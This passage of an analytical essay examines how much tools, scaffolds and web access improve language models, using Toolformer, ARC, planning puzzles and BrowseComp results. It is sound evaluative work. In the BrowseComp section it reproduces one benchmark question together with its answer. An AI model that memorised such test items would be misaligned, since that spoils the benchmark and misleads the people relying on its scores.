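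| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer without calls | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing facts (SQuAD part of LAMA) | 17.8% | 22.1% | 33.8% | 26.8% |
| Maths word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5% | 14.8% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| Dates (Dateset) | 3.9% | 5.9% | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 43.9% | 46.7% | 48.8% | 65.9% |

Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations by the survey's estimate, about 20 times the 1.5 × 10²² for GPT-J. Toolformer, a version of GPT-J trained to use tools, beat GPT-3 on facts, sums and dates, so Davidson and colleagues put its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on those tests above 20. The extra training used only about 0.1% of GPT-J's original compute. On trivia, Toolformer did worse than GPT-3 but beat OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model trained with about seven times GPT-J's compute, which puts the CEG there above 7. The translator brought no significant improvement,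 so its CEG is 1.

The three wins over GPT-3 have different causes, and none quite shows that a tool is worth 20 times the compute. Answering the date questions, such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago, requires knowing today's date, which a model can't learn from any amount of old text. GPT-3 did worse on these questions than GPT-J. There is therefore no C′ to estimate here, and the figure of 20 reflects only the size of the largest model in the comparison.

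On the missing facts, Toolformer called the question-answering system 98.1% of the time. That system is Atlas, a language model with a search engine attached. The comparison leaves out the compute that went into Atlas, so it overstates how much compute Toolformer saves.

The calculator is a better example, because the model must pick out the right numbers and operation from a word problem before it can use the tool. But some of Toolformer's gain came from training. It still scored 14.8% with tool calls disabled, about twice GPT-J's score and slightly more than GPT-3's. Schick and colleagues suspect that training on many calculations with their results improved the model's own arithmetic.

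The researchers also made part of the decision about when to call a tool. A model normally writes the most likely next token, but Toolformer began a call whenever the token that opens one was among the ten most likely, with a limit of one call per question. Under the normal rule, it would have called a tool on just 8.5% of the questions in WebQuestions, another trivia set, and scored 19.3%. Under the looser rule, it always called one and scored 26.3%. On this test, the absence of a call under the normal rule was only a weak sign that the model could answer without one. It scored 19.9% on the questions where it made no call, against 18.9% on the whole set with calls switched off. The difference was larger on one set of missing facts, 44.3% against 34.9%.

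Schick and colleagues repeated the training on four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, to find out how large a model must be to benefit from tools. They gave the models the calculator, the Wikipedia search and the question-answering system. Below about 775 million parameters, the tools made almost no difference, except for the search engine, which seems to have been easier to use. Above that size, the models got better both at the tests without tools and at using the tools, so GPT-J still did much better with tools than without them. All the models had the same calculator, so the smallest ones' failure to benefit from it supports the view that tools multiply reasoning, although the threshold applies only to models of that era trained this way.

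### The picture in 2023

The survey gives similar estimates for other techniques, together with what they cost.

| Technique | CEG | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, sums and dates; 1 on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Retrieval (the model consults similar passages as it writes) | Over 43 on one collection of text; almost nothing on two others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
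| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | About 9 on some maths and common-sense tests; less on others | None | Up to 10 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on school maths | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| LATS, an agent that explores many attempts | Over 10 on programming problems | None | About 80 times |

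In Epoch AI's summary of the same title, the gains typically fall between 5 and 30, the range Aschenbrenner quotes. That is 0.7 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, the unit he uses. A small company or a university could afford the training. Running costs vary much more. By the survey's count, Toolformer's tools added no running cost. Neither did WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser, which had a CEG of about 13. The LATS agent multiplied the cost of each answer by 80. Its CEG also rests on a guess, because it compares GPT-3.5 with LATS to GPT-4 without it, and OpenAI had not published the training compute of either model.

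### Why the gains do not multiply

It is tempting to multiply these figures together. A model with Toolformer's tools, chain of thought, 100 attempts with a checker and an agent scaffold would then have a CEG of

20 × 9 × 26 × 10 = 46,800,

or 4.7 orders of magnitude. That is about as much as Aschenbrenner's low estimate for all the progress in compute and algorithms between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the true figure for such combinations is far below the product, though they found too few studies to measure it. Overlap is one likely reason. Once a calculator has removed the slips in arithmetic, a checker has fewer mistakes left to catch.

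The gains are also narrower than those from more training compute, which improves a model at nearly everything. A calculator helps only with calculation, so a CEG of 20 on word problems does not make a small model equal to a large one in general, and the survey includes a warning against reading it that way. Chain of thought and agent scaffolds help with a broader range of tasks, but their gains also varied a great deal from one test to the next.

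The published results may flatter the techniques too. Researchers who invent a technique choose which tests to report, and they are more likely to include a comparison with a larger model if their technique wins it. The larger model may also be a weak opponent. For another estimate, the survey uses a rule of thumb by which the best number of training tokens is about twice the square root of the number of operations. For GPT-3, the rule gives

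2 × √(3.1 × 10²³) ≈ 1.1 trillion tokens.

GPT-3 was trained on only 300 billion tokens. A smaller model trained with the same compute on more text would have been harder for Toolformer to beat, so the lower bound of 20 may be too high. Davidson and colleagues make the same criticism of their chain-of-thought estimate, which uses Google's PaLM, and they found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with newer models.

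A very high CEG may only mean that extra compute helps little on a particular test. The survey's curve for Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on scientific text, gives a CEG of 1.2 million on competition mathematics when the model also takes a vote among many answers. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. The CEG has no meaning for jobs that a model cannot do at all without a scaffold, such as running a chemistry experiment on robotic equipment, although tools may matter most for these jobs.

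Eli and Joel, two researchers who worked with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to turn the survey into a forecast so that risk assessments could allow for tools and scaffolds added after a model's release. They made very rough estimates of how fast the gains grow, but concluded mainly that the data were insufficient. They called for experiments on how techniques combine, and for testing dangerous abilities directly instead of estimating them from the CEG.

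### The same test with and without tools in 2026

AI companies now often publish a model's scores on the same test with and without tools, which avoids the problem of comparing Toolformer with a different model. They commonly use Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. The questions are meant to be hard for specialists and not answerable with a quick web search.

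Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives scores with and without tools for three models. In the run with tools, Fable 5.1 could search the web, open pages and run code. Anthropic blocked pages known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a page. The scores for an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on Anthropic's results. The table gives the month of each model's system card. The last column divides the gain from tools by the percentage of questions the model missed without them.

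| Model | Month in 2026 | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

On this exam, the gain from tools has shrunk as models have improved. This is partly because better models leave fewer mistakes for tools to correct, but the gain also fell as a share of those mistakes. The gain follows a model's ability more closely than its release date. Opus 5 is newer than Fable 5, but it scored slightly lower without tools and gained a little more from them.

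Some of the decline may come from how Anthropic ran the tests. With tools, Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens per question, and software condensed its earlier work every 50,000 tokens to make room. Fable 5.1 had a limit of one million tokens with or without tools. Mythos Preview's larger gain may therefore come partly from longer thinking. Fable 5.1's gain may also come partly from using more tokens, even with equal limits, because a model that searches and runs code may use more of its allowance than one that only thinks. Differences of a point or less mean little, since Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1 with tools later rose from 65.0% to 65.6%.

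Three models from other companies scored lower without tools, and two of them gained more from tools than any Claude model in the table. CodingFleet's review of Fable 5 reproduces Anthropic's comparison table, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 41.4% to 52.2% with tools and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 44.4% to 51.4%. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek's own results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, which rose from 42.7% to 60.0%. The three models' tool-free scores were within three points of one another, but their gains ranged from 7 to 17 points, so the tool-free score doesn't determine how much a model gains from tools. The difference may come from training in tool use or from the tools themselves, which DeepSeek does not describe in detail.

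DeepSeek's model trailed Fable 5.1 by 18.2 points without tools and by only 5.0 with them. In this case, search and code largely substituted for a stronger model on single exam questions.

Tools helped far more on Chartography, a test of 100 tasks about specialised charts such as contour maps and wind roses. The models could crop the image and analyse it with code.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of misses |
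| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 47.6 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 53.4 | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 43.6 | 76% |

The gain in points is again smallest for the strongest model, but only because it made fewer mistakes without tools. Tools removed about three-quarters of each model's mistakes, so the models seem to have been equally good at using them. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools also corrected a smaller share of Fable 5.1's mistakes, perhaps because neither a search nor a program could help with the questions it still missed.

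Companies rarely publish the training compute of their newest models, so outsiders can't calculate a CEG from these scores, but they can compare the gain from tools with the gain from a newer version of the same model. Fable 5 with tools beat Fable 5.1 without them on both tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added 6.0 points to Fable 5's score, while moving to Fable 5.1 without tools added 3.1. On the charts, tools added 47.6 points and the new version added 6.0.

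Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 that November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that it scored 73.4% on Chartography without tools, against 44.8% for Fable 5.1. That gain of 28.6 points is about two-thirds of what Fable 5.1 had gained from tools. Tools can now add at most 26.6 points on that test. They have even less room to improve scores on ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level mathematics problems. Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, scored 91.3% there without tools and 93.9% with them, a difference of five answers in 196 attempts.

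Scores on Humanity's Last Exam still have room for a larger gain. Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, 8.6 points above Fable 5.1. That increase is larger than the gain from adding tools to any model in the Claude table. The product page gives no score for Fable 5.2 without tools, so the increase could come from what the model knows, how well it reasons or how well it searches. In the same comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools, less than Fable 5.1 scored without them.

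## Whether tools help on problems a model has not met before

Even a hard exam question resembles things a model has read. Critics such as Chollet expect tools to fail on problems unlike anything in the training data, and Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to be such problems. Since 2024, researchers have given these puzzles to weak and strong models, with and without code tools. Comparing the results comes close to directly testing whether a tool can substitute for general reasoning.

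### Eight thousand programs for one puzzle

An ARC puzzle is made of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. A puzzle might give three solved examples, each with green lines on a black background. In the outputs, only the black areas that the lines completely enclose turn yellow. The solver must then produce the output for a fourth grid. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version of the test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

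In Python the rule takes a few lines. The program starts at the edge of the grid, spreads through every black cell it can reach without crossing green, and turns the remaining black cells yellow. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, write programs of this kind. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes the method:

1. Show GPT-4o the puzzle as images and as text. For many puzzles, the text lists where each colour occurs, groups touching cells into shapes and marks the cells that change between input and output.
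2. Add handwritten examples of careful reasoning about other puzzles, and ask GPT-4o to work out the rule and then write a program for it.
3. Do this about 5,000 times.
4. Run the programs on the solved examples. Take the 12 most promising, show GPT-4o what each one actually produced, and ask it for corrected versions, about 3,000 in all.
5. Let the programs that get every example right vote on the test grid, and submit the three most common answers.

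On 100 puzzles from ARC's public test set, this method got 50% right, with a standard error of 5 points. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-4o by itself scored 5%, though not on the same 100 puzzles. The best earlier system had scored slightly over 50% on the public puzzles and 34% on a hidden set. Greenblatt at first compared the new result with the 34% and called it a record, but accepted the correction when readers pointed out the difference. A version with 2,048 programs per puzzle later scored 43%, according to ARC Prize.

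### Who did the reasoning

Much of the score came from the search. Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points. If only one program in 8,000 is right, 8,000 independent attempts will include a right one 63% of the time. But this helps only if something can pick out the right program. In ARC, the solved examples make that possible with almost no computation, though a wrong program can sometimes pass them. In the puzzle with the green lines, a program that looks for green somewhere to the left and right of each black cell might pass all three examples and fail on the fourth grid. Most problems at work don't come with solved examples.

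Greenblatt also spent six days on the design. With 1,024 programs per puzzle, the first prompt scored 25% and the best one 30%. A mixture of prompts, with 5,120 programs, scored 37%, and the correction step raised this to 50%. Greenblatt estimates that, without corrections, the first prompt would have needed 1.5 million programs to reach 50%. By that estimate, better prompts and the correction step reduced the number of programs needed by a factor of about 180.

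GPT-4o still had to supply the ideas. A few thousand random Python programs would contain no solutions, so its guesses must already have been close. Greenblatt uses this to argue against Chollet's claim that language models cannot learn while running. He reasons that if solving half of these puzzles takes some learning on the spot, and choosing among 6,000 programs is too crude to count as learning, then GPT-4o must have done some learning itself. In a reply that a reader quotes below the essay, Chollet says the method is one he had long recommended, a search through programs in which the language model points to the right area and the programs that work when run are kept.

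Both descriptions fit what happened. GPT-4o found the rules, though only in a tiny share of its attempts, and the interpreter checked them far better than GPT-4o could have. But it was Greenblatt who decided, after studying this kind of puzzle, to have GPT-4o write thousands of programs and to compare them with the examples. A different kind of problem would have needed a different design. This is only weak evidence that a tool can replace general reasoning, because a person had already done the part that critics say models cannot do.

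A score of 50% may not require much general reasoning. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only seven million parameters and does nothing except transform grids, scored 45% on the same version of the test (ARC Prize, 2025).

### Newer models and Poetiq's scaffold

Six months after Greenblatt's experiment, a preview version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to think at length, scored 75.7% on a set of ARC puzzles hidden from the public. With 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%. It wrote no Python and had no handmade prompts for grids. ARC Prize suspects that o3 searches among possible chains of thought much as Greenblatt's method searched among programs, but with a learned judgement of each chain instead of an interpreter to test each program, though nobody outside OpenAI could confirm this.

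OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of ARC's public training puzzles, so the benchmark was not entirely new to it. The preview also cost about $26 per puzzle even in the cheaper setting, while ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 for each. Even so, reasoning training and long thinking improved on GPT-4o's 5% by more than Greenblatt's scaffold had.

In March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that take people about five minutes each. The startup Poetiq built a scaffold for it around existing models. The Decoder describes a loop in which the system proposes a solution, evaluates the feedback, refines the solution and checks its own work before answering. The scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, which ARC Prize confirmed, and raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. That is a third fewer errors at about 38 times the cost. Gemini 3 Deep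 Think, Google's own way of making Gemini think longer, scored lower and cost more, with 45% at $77.16 per problem according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

Scaffolds like this depended on good models. ARC Prize found that outsiders could not get a meaningful gain in reliability by adding a refinement loop until the commercial models of late 2025, and that the method still required a model with knowledge of the subject. Poetiq reported a similar improvement for Claude Opus 4.5, at about twice the cost. By March 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and a newer Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. IntuitionLabs also lists a scaffolded system at 97.9%. A few months of model development had therefore raised scores more than Poetiq's loop had, though scaffolds could still improve on the newer models.

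By then, the puzzles may no longer have been very unfamiliar to the models. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. The model then has practice with the same kind of puzzle, even if it has never seen the hidden ones. ARC Prize believes that something like this helped models on the first two versions of ARC, by an unknown amount.

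### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and a few possible actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. The hidden games differ deliberately from the public ones. The score rewards economy. If a strong human player needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model scores

(h / a)²,

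up to a small bonus for beating the human. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. At launch every leading model scored below 1% overall.

The foundation had hired researchers to build scaffolds while working with only three of the games, then tried those scaffolds on the other public games. On a variant of one of these other games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a scaffold and 97.1% with one. On another, it scored zero both ways. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes from such results that success with a handmade scaffold does not carry over to unseen games, but the scaffold did carry over to the first of these two. It seems to have contained a strategy that happened to suit that game and didn't help in the other. Someone with an unfamiliar problem can't tell in advance whether a scaffold will help.

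Schema, the scaffold that makes a model test its theories as programs, later brought GPT-5.6 Sol to about 95% on the public games. But much of what limited models' scores had nothing to do with code. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves when the record grew long. As a result, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary, the score tripled and the model wrote only a sixth as much.

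ARC Prize now reports results with and without tools for some models. The table combines ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, and figures for two later models from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
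| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The gain comes from the model's own earlier thoughts, not from an outside program or person solving the game. This is good evidence for Aschenbrenner's view that ordinary use can hide an ability. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts such settings as fair if they are general, open to all users and not made for ARC. The table also suggests that memory helps stronger models more. With memory, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 29% of what it had missed and GPT-6 Astra recovered nearly everything, though they played different sets of games with slightly different setups.

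GPT-6 Astra also made something like a tool for itself. ARC Prize observed that it turned each game into logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. In Chollet's terms, this looks very much like building a new program on the spot. The model finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person.

Smaller models still benefit from a lot of help. ARC Prize's 2026 competition required systems to run offline on limited hardware. In the results released on December 4, the best score on ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles was 91.25%, by Yi-Chia Chen, up from 24% a year earlier. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the two contests' public leaderboards. It used a compressed open model that wrote and tested programs, and in ARC-AGI-3's games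 it saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 are close to the maximum, and the foundation plans a fourth version of ARC-AGI for early 2027. Faisal says it will test whether systems can invent new ideas rather than apply known ones.

### Problems that models cannot see properly

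Some of GPT-4o's failures on ARC came from poor vision, which can look like poor reasoning. Greenblatt found that the model often misreported which colours were where, and that it could not read the cells at all in grids larger than 12 by 12. The text descriptions in the prompt partly made up for this.

Longer thinking is unlikely to correct such errors, because the model would still be reasoning from a misread picture. Tools can help more. On the specialised charts of Chartography, letting the Claude models crop and analyse the image removed about three-quarters of their mistakes. Because the tools made up for poor image reading, we can infer little from this large gain about whether they can make up for poor reasoning.

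### Stacking blocks under other names

Blocks world problems come as text, so solving them doesn't require vision. The solver can move only one block at a time. The disguised version uses different words but keeps the same logic.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview on both versions in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). Their figures and the earlier results from Kambhampati's group let readers compare adding a tool with training a model to reason.

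| System | Plain | Disguised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | About 35% | Almost none |
| GPT-4-era models with a plan checker, up to 15 rounds | 82% | About 10% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, the best ordinary model in the 2024 test | 62.6% | Under 5% |
| o1-preview alone | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The checker closed most of the gap between GPT-4 and o1-preview on the plain version, but very little of it on the disguised version, because the older models rarely produced a good plan for it to accept. The critics had predicted this pattern for unfamiliar problems. Their prediction that models would continue to lack the ability was less accurate, since o1-preview solved half the disguised problems without a tool.

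O1-preview was still far from a reliable planner. Its score fell to 37.3% when the problems used random strings of letters as names, and it solved only about 24% of plain problems that needed at least 20 steps. A conventional planning program solved everything in a fraction of a second. That program is a nearly perfect substitute for reasoning about blocks for anyone who can state the problem in its language.

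Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names in the tasks still lowered the scores of all three models they tested, but by less than earlier studies had reported.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple questioned whether reasoning models reason at all. They tested models on four puzzles, increasing the size of each step by step. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began using fewer tokens to reason, even though they had plenty left.

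The puzzles grow at very different rates.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi, n discs | 2ⁿ − 1 | Nearly perfect at 5 discs (31 moves); at 10 discs (1,023 moves), about 100 correct moves before an error |
| River crossing, 3 pairs of people | 11 | Failed after about 4 correct moves |
| Checker jumping, n pieces of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | Fell to zero as n grew |
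| Blocks world | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks | Fell to zero as the number grew |

Claude could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only four in a river crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that this is because the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, while river crossings with more than two pairs are rare online. They also put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size, so the difficulty there was carrying out a known method without error.

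Alex Lawsen replied to the Apple paper within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens per move, listing them all would take about 330,000 tokens, and the models had a limit of 64,000. The Apple researchers had also marked models wrong for failing to solve river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote one in under 5,000 tokens.

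The reply explains the failures on the largest puzzles. It doesn't explain the errors on the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, where a solution takes only about 10,000 tokens, or the failure on the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved. Programs for solving the Tower of Hanoi are also as well known as the puzzle, so writing one is no evidence of reasoning about something new.

In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) repeated the puzzles, giving three ordinary models and their reasoning counterparts a Python interpreter and a scratchpad for intermediate results. With suitable tools, the reasoning models beat the ordinary ones at every level of difficulty, including the levels where thinking had seemed not to help. The reasoning models made better use of the same interpreter.

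Egg Syntax's definition of general reasoning includes both working in careful steps and handling new situations, and these experiments separate the two fairly well. Python substitutes almost completely for the model's own careful steps, because it can carry out a thousand moves without error. In a new situation, the model still has to supply a method for Python to carry out. On the disguised blocks problems, the model had no such method and the tool added little.

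### How Egg Syntax's forecasts turned out

In June 2024, Egg Syntax gave probabilities for several predictions in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Egg Syntax gave a 10% chance that language models on their own would solve 85% of the ARC puzzles before hybrid systems like Greenblatt's did. The o3 preview reached 87.5% that December, when the best combination of entries from the ARC competition stood at 81%, so the forecast received a Brier score of 0.81. This result can be disputed because the 87.5% run exceeded the leaderboard's spending limit and used 1,024 samples per puzzle. The prize money also went to offline competition systems, two years later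 and for the harder ARC-AGI-2. But o3 needed no interpreter, and the forecast was about whether models would need one.

The 60% forecast was that the next generation of models (GPT-5 or Claude 4) would reach the same mark with Python and a simple loop, using at most 10,000 calls per puzzle. This probably came true in late 2025, which gives the forecast a score of 0.16. The Decoder reports that Poetiq's system, which used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, had largely solved the first ARC test by then. On the harder test, its loop cost about 38 times as much as a single run of Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests it made far fewer than 10,000 calls per puzzle. The result is somewhat uncertain because Egg Syntax defined a generation by its increase in training compute, and the companies don't publish that figure.

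Egg Syntax also gave a 65% chance that the current kind of model, with scaffolds and tools, would become able to do original AI research, and admitted that there was no precise way to settle the prediction. Models have clearly done original research in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. In AI research, models have designed scaffolds that raised another model's scores, which is modest original work. If that counts, the forecast came true and scores 0.12, but it is still open if "original AI research" means replacing a research team.

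The 10% forecast was the worst of the three. Egg Syntax overestimated tools relative to models, thinking a language model would need an interpreter to get through ARC. Within six months, OpenAI had trained a model that could do it by reasoning, without an interpreter.

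## What internet access adds

The web can supply information that a code interpreter can't compute, such as a fact the model never learned, last week's news, or someone else's written solution to the same problem. The model still has to decide what to search for, which pages to believe, how to combine their contents, and when to stop. Kannegieter thinks these decisions take general intelligence. Several experiments have since varied web access and the model separately, which gives some idea of how much each contributes.

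### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser, making it an early example of a language model that could browse the web. On each turn, the model received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its earlier steps. It then issued a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. After at most 100 commands, it used the passages it had quoted to write an answer with citations.

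GPT-3 could not use the browser without training because it had not learned the commands. The researchers recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the second model scored highest.

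Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Human judges preferred WebGPT's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The Reddit result is weaker evidence of accuracy because the researchers removed WebGPT's citations for that comparison, which left the judges little to check the facts against.

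Davidson and colleagues put WebGPT's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 13 because training on eight times as many demonstrations improved its answers more than increasing the model from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, which took about 13 times the compute. But every model in that comparison had the browser, so the figure measures the value of practice at browsing, not the value of web access itself.

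Their other estimate does compare models with and without the web. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a model with 760 million parameters gained more from browsing and choosing among several answers than from growing to 175 billion parameters. That makes the CEG more than 220, but the figure is inflated because GPT-3's share of truthful and informative answers did not rise with its size. WebGPT's share did, which suggests that larger models made better use of the web. However, the larger versions also had more answers to choose from.

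### BrowseComp

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The question writers started from an answer and worked backwards to a question. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that asks for a publication from before June 2023 about cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. One of its three authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal, and another has a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making*. Looking up the authors confirms this in a few minutes, but a search for assistant professors in West Bengal would return far too many people to check.

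The table combines early BrowseComp scores reported in *WebSailor* (2025) with results from *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), a separate Chinese test of 289 questions. Deep Research is OpenAI's research agent, which searches repeatedly, reads what it finds and writes a report with sources.

| System | Web access | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.6% | 6.2% |
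| GPT-4o with browsing | Yes | 1.9% | – |
| o1, a reasoning model | No | – | 29.1% |
| Deep Research | Yes | 51.5% | 42.9% |

Web access added 1.3 percentage points to GPT-4o's score. Deep Research, which also had web access, answered about half the questions. OpenAI trained Deep Research on tasks that required a browser and Python, using the same reinforcement learning methods as for o1. According to OpenAI's system card for the agent, *deep research*, this training covered searching, clicking, scrolling and interpreting files.

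GPT-4o's scores are low partly because of how BrowseComp's questions were chosen. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that the benchmark's creators confirmed ChatGPT could not solve the questions, with or without browsing. But they also confirmed that an early version of Deep Research could not solve them, so this selection probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

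On the Chinese test, o1 beat eight of the nine AI search products without using the web. In one question, the model must name a television drama whose second female lead began acting in 1993 and whose female lead is married to a man from Huzhou. A model that has learned about many dramas and actors can check each drama against the clues. Without the web, DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.2% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 8.7%. R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base model as V3, so the two had learned much the same facts in pre-training, and R1's advantage probably came mostly from reasoning with those facts.

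Reasoning also made a difference when models had the same access. *WebSailor* reports scores for two models with 32 billion parameters in the same search scaffold. On the Chinese questions, the ordinary model, Qwen-2.5-32B, scored 2.4% and the reasoning model, QwQ-32B, scored 17.9%. On the original BrowseComp, the ordinary model scored 0.1% and the reasoning model 2.8%, so general reasoning training was far from enough for the harder searches.

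Scores have since risen close to the maximum. Steel.dev's public leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% in July 2026, working as a single agent with a budget of ten million tokens. OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, measured 89.0% for the same model in August, with a search engine from Perplexity and up to 25 rounds of searching.

### Finding the evidence and reading it

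A wrong answer on BrowseComp can mean the model never found the right page or that it misunderstood the page. To separate these possibilities, Chen and colleagues replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They kept 830 of the questions, and people checked that the collection contained the evidence for each. The models searched with either an engine that matches keywords or one that uses a neural network to match meanings. For two models, the researchers also skipped the search and put all the evidence into the prompt.

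| Model | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Given the evidence | Searches per question, by meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% | 8.7 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | – | 21.7 |

When given the evidence, Qwen3-32B scored within about 10 points of GPT-4.1, but it was 25 points behind when both had to search. Most of the difficulty was therefore in finding the evidence. When researchers searched for the full question, even the better search engine returned only 14.5% of the necessary documents in its first five results. An agent has to break the question up, follow a lead and try another when that fails. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, although it was instructed to use the search tool.

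People who already knew the answer chose which pages counted as evidence, so the 93.5% is not what a model would achieve with perfect web access.

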